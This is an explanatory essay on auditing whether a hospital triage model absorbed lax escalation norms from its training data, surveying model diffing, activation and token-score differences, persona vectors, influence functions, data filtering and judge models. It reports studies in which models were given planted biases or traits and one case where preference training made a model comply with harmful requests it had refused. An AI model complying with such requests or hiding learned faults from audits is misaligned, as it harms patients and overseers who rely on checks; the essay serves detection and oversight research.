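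The formula assumes each model gets its own vignettes. Giving both models the same vignettes can greatly reduce the number needed. For example, if 8% of the cases are escalated by the first model alone and another 2% by the second alone, about 215 shared vignettes are enough.

Variation between training runs further increases the number of vignettes needed. If retraining on the same decisions typically moves the escalation rate by 3 percentage points, the hospital would need about 1,000 separate vignettes per group, spread over ten runs, or about 2,800 spread over five. With three runs per group, no number of vignettes would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference, because adding vignettes only makes the estimates for the same three models more precise.

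A hospital that already suspected the threshold could test the models only on patients who score 6. The seniors' models would escalate about 20% of them and a strict group's models nearly all, so a couple of dozen cases would be enough. The hospital needs hundreds of vignettes mainly because it doesn't know which cases would show the difference.

#### The nearest studies

A limited search found no study that trained matched models on data from senior and junior practitioners. The closest study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), compares groups that differ in gender, politics and ethnicity. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. The researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven base models.

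Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and the models trained on men's ratings wrote more toxic answers. Conservative participants gave higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal participants did, as did Black participants compared with White participants, and the models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings showed less of it. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the more generous ratings scored worse, as one would expect if models learn leniency from their raters. The models' scores differed by only about 3 to 5 percentage points, and models trained on ratings of one quality showed no significant difference on the other.

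This is decent evidence that a group's standards can survive training, but it isn't quite the matched experiment. Each person rated only five answers, so the groups shared a pool of cases but didn't all judge every case. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, so "worse" means worse according to that model's scores. The raters' norms also may not have loosened at all.

Ali and colleagues also found that the way developers combine ratings affects how toxic the model is. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 when they kept only answers on which all raters agreed. Some of the difference may be due to the smaller data sets that remained. But a hospital that ran the matched experiment should probably keep each nurse's decision instead of reducing every group to a consensus.

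Balagopalan and colleagues came close with a different method. They kept the items the same and changed the question, but they list experts among the populations still to be tested.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Few hospitals will pay for dozens of training runs, but many developers still have a copy of the model from before it learned from experts. They can give both versions the same cases and list the decisions that changed. This requires no access to the model's internals or training data.

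The method can find faults that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared versions of OLMo 2, an open model, from before and after preference training, using 100 answers to each of 120 prompts. The later version complied with certain harmful requests that the earlier one had refused. The change was large, but it appeared only when the requests had a particular form, so test cases without that form would have missed it.

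Even careful developers can cause such side effects. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that training on two public preference data sets improved models' general performance but made them less robust to some harmful requests, even though the people who built one of the sets were trying hard to make good models.

When testing for hardened norms, choosing which earlier version of the model to compare against is a bigger problem than choosing the prompts. If the base model has already absorbed a profession's relaxed habits from its pre-training text, training on the seniors' decisions may change very little. The comparison would then show little difference, even if the trained model leaves every patient with a score of 6 in the waiting room.

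#### Changes in the scores for words

Two versions of a model can give the same answer while one of them comes much closer to giving a different one. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes in the scores a model assigns to every possible next token. They run both versions on ordinary web text and calculate, at each position:

change = score after training − score before training

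They then list the tokens that most often appear among the biggest increases. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may favour "cake" even in texts about other subjects. In models with planted biases, this list pointed to more than a third of the biases, even though the researchers were not looking for any particular one.

Both versions must divide text into the same tokens, and someone has to interpret the list. The method also works better for traits that have their own vocabulary. A habit of leaving patients who score 6 to wait might raise the score for "wait" in a triage conversation, but there is little reason to expect the habit to show up in random web pages.

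#### Changes in internal activity

Other researchers compare the two models' activations, the signals passing between layers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in their activations. They translated this average into words. When they also added it to the trained model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its training data.

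An AI agent then had to work out from these results what the model had been trained to do. It identified the broad aim for 91% of 33 models, whereas an agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The first agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

Researchers had used narrow training to give all 33 models strong traits, such as false facts about baking, a love of cats or reckless financial advice. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim of the training. Ordinary chat training left almost no readable trace. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to read. A triage model that also learned from discharge letters and textbooks would be much harder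 to read.

Kocher and colleagues found that token scores are less affected by unrelated training text. Their method still picked out relevant tokens when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as target text. But the target text still made up a third of the data and was all on one subject.

These success rates measure different things, so they don't show which method is best overall. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that one method's figure may be the share of suspicious inputs it catches, while another's is the grade a language model gives an agent's description of the whole model.

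### Persona vectors

A hospital that can describe what it is worried about can use a method that takes less work. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can find such a direction from only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can then measure how far a model's activity leans in that direction before the model starts its answer.

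Persona vectors can also screen data before any training takes place. For each example, the developer compares the answer in the training data with the answer the model would have given by itself:

expected shift = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

Here v is the persona vector, and the result measures how much further the training answer lies in that direction than the model's own answer. Suppose the trait is complacency about patients getting worse. If a nurse's reply measures 2.0 in that direction and the model's own reply measures 0.5, the result is 1.5, and training on the example should push the model towards complacency. If the model is already as complacent as the nurse, the result is zero, so this check also misses habits that the base model shares with the demonstrators.

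Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this screening on four data sets, each with faulty examples making up half of it. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and had a language model rate how evil its answers were. Screening worked well for bad medical advice and objectionable opinions, which resemble the behaviour they tested for, but was unreliable for mistakes in mathematics. A simpler version that leaves out the comparison with the model's own answer sometimes found none of the harmful mathematics examples.

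They also tried it on conversations that volunteers had written for an open-source assistant, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the simpler version ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. This is the closest persona vectors have come to being tested on a faint trait that nobody planted. But the score tended to rise with the amount of data, so a smaller set would have helped anyway. Openly toxic messages are also easier to filter out than a calm suggestion to wait until morning.

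Developers can use the same directions to monitor a model during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extracts seven of them from the model before training, then uses 115 neutral prompts to measure each saved version's position along them. This could show when a model starts to drift, but only if the drift is in one of the seven traits.

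Medicine may be a difficult field for this approach. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited open models for 53 traits and classed only 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model as intractable, but these were concentrated in clinicians' failure modes and traits close to harm. The full procedure took about 13 hours of GPU time per trait, though the paper's shortcut agreed with its results about 90% of the time.

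A vector also has to correspond to something the model represents as a trait. The model may have a direction for complacency, but it is much less likely to have one for escalating at 7 instead of 5, and a nurse who uses that threshold need not be complacent about anything else.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

If the hospital has found lax behaviour and still has the training data, it can ask which examples were responsible. *Training-data attribution* estimates how much a behaviour would change if one example counted for slightly more. The classic version is the influence function:

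influence of an example = −(behaviour gradient) · H⁻¹ · (loss gradient of the example)

A gradient lists how quickly a quantity changes as each model weight changes. Training moves the weights against the loss gradient, and the formula estimates whether that movement would strengthen or weaken the behaviour. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole data set curves, and dividing by it accounts for how much the change would raise the loss on the other examples.

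This example uses a model with two weights and ignores H. Laxity rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second. If one nurse's decision changes the weights by 3 and −1, its influence is 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7, so it makes the model laxer. A decision that changes them by −1 and 2 has an influence of −4 and makes the model stricter.

To test such influence estimates, researchers remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the behaviour weakens. In their work on bad career advice, Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each comparison. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered misalignment a little, but removing the least influential fifth raised it by almost 10 percentage points. The scores were therefore informative, even though every example was bad advice.

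The rankings did not transfer well to other models. Two training runs of the same model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but between different models the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. A hospital that used one model to identify which nurses' decisions were harmful therefore couldn't rely on the answer for another model.

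Goodfire used a method that needs less compute to trace the fault in OLMo 2 that nobody had planted. The researchers calculated how the model's internal activity differed between its new, harmful answers and its old refusals, then searched 378,000 preference pairs for similar differences. Removing the 30,000 closest matches and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut it by 78%, which suggests that many of the pairs were mislabelled.

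Twenty models had written the answers in the data. Removing the answers from the four worst contributors reduced the behaviour by 84%, more than removing individual examples did. The hospital could similarly leave out data from particular nurses, which would help if a few had hardened but not if they all had.

#### Faint habits

Rosser and Lee report a less encouraging result in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They planted a fault by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each filtering method to select half of the data for removal.

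| How the examples were chosen | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained to recognise the behaviour | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

They then tested seven habits that OLMo 3 shows after ordinary training, such as presenting both sides of a question or telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of training examples that each method ranked as most responsible for a habit. For most habits, this weakened the habit no more than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model say it any less. Filtering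 reliably weakened only one habit, refusing harmful requests.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these habits were already present in the model, as part of what it had learned about how an assistant behaves, and that training only brought them out. Models trained only on programming problems also picked up most of them. Alternatively, the habits may be spread so thinly across the data that no small set of examples is responsible.

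Hardened norms are probably more like these habits than like planted financial advice, since they are common in a profession and mild in any single case. If so, the hospital might delete the worst of the seniors' decisions, retrain, and see no improvement. The experiment was small, though. Rosser and Lee used 1% of the usual training data, adjusted only part of the model, and tested each habit with 100 questions.

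Researchers can also examine a suspicious model indirectly, by studying a student distilled from it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that this can reveal traits the original model does not report.

### When the judge shares the norm

The best method in Rosser and Lee's table was a language model that read the examples. It succeeded because it already classified reckless financial advice as bad. If it had classified the advice as sound, it would have kept all of it.

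Every method here depends on a standard in this way. Comparing two versions of a model treats the earlier one as normal, and a persona vector starts from someone's description of a fault. Attribution needs a measure of the behaviour before it can trace the behaviour to any training example, and in most of these studies that measure was a language model's score. If the scoring model has learned from the same profession as the triage model, it may not penalise telling a patient who scores 6 to wait until morning. It would then give full marks to both the models trained on seniors and the models trained on new nurses.

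A second judge model is a weak check on the first. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between the scores of their judge, a Qwen model, and those of GPT-4.1 mini. This suggests there is little random error in the scores, but two models trained on much the same text could easily share a blind spot.

Models used as judges can also agree more with one group of people than with another. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), three researchers and two student assistants looked for moralising language in the same texts. The researchers, who had worked on the project for longer, found it in 38% of the texts, and the students found it in 23% to 24%. Language models agreed more with the students. Here experience made people more likely to identify a case, which is the opposite of hardening. But a developer who used one of those models to compare the two groups would have concluded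 that the students were right, even though the model's agreement with them was not evidence that they were.

The hospital can rely less on a judge by asking it a narrower question. Anyone can check the answer to "Does this reply tell the patient to come in now?", whereas "Is this reply safe?" lets the judge apply its own threshold. The hospital can then count how many patients each model escalates and measure the gap between the two counts. It still needs the protocol, the patients' outcomes or another reference standard from outside the group to decide which model is right.

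If it does want a judge's opinion on safety, it can first test the judge on pairs of replies to patients who score 5 or 6. The two replies could be identical except that one follows the protocol and the other advises waiting. A judge that scores both equally can't detect this norm in any model.
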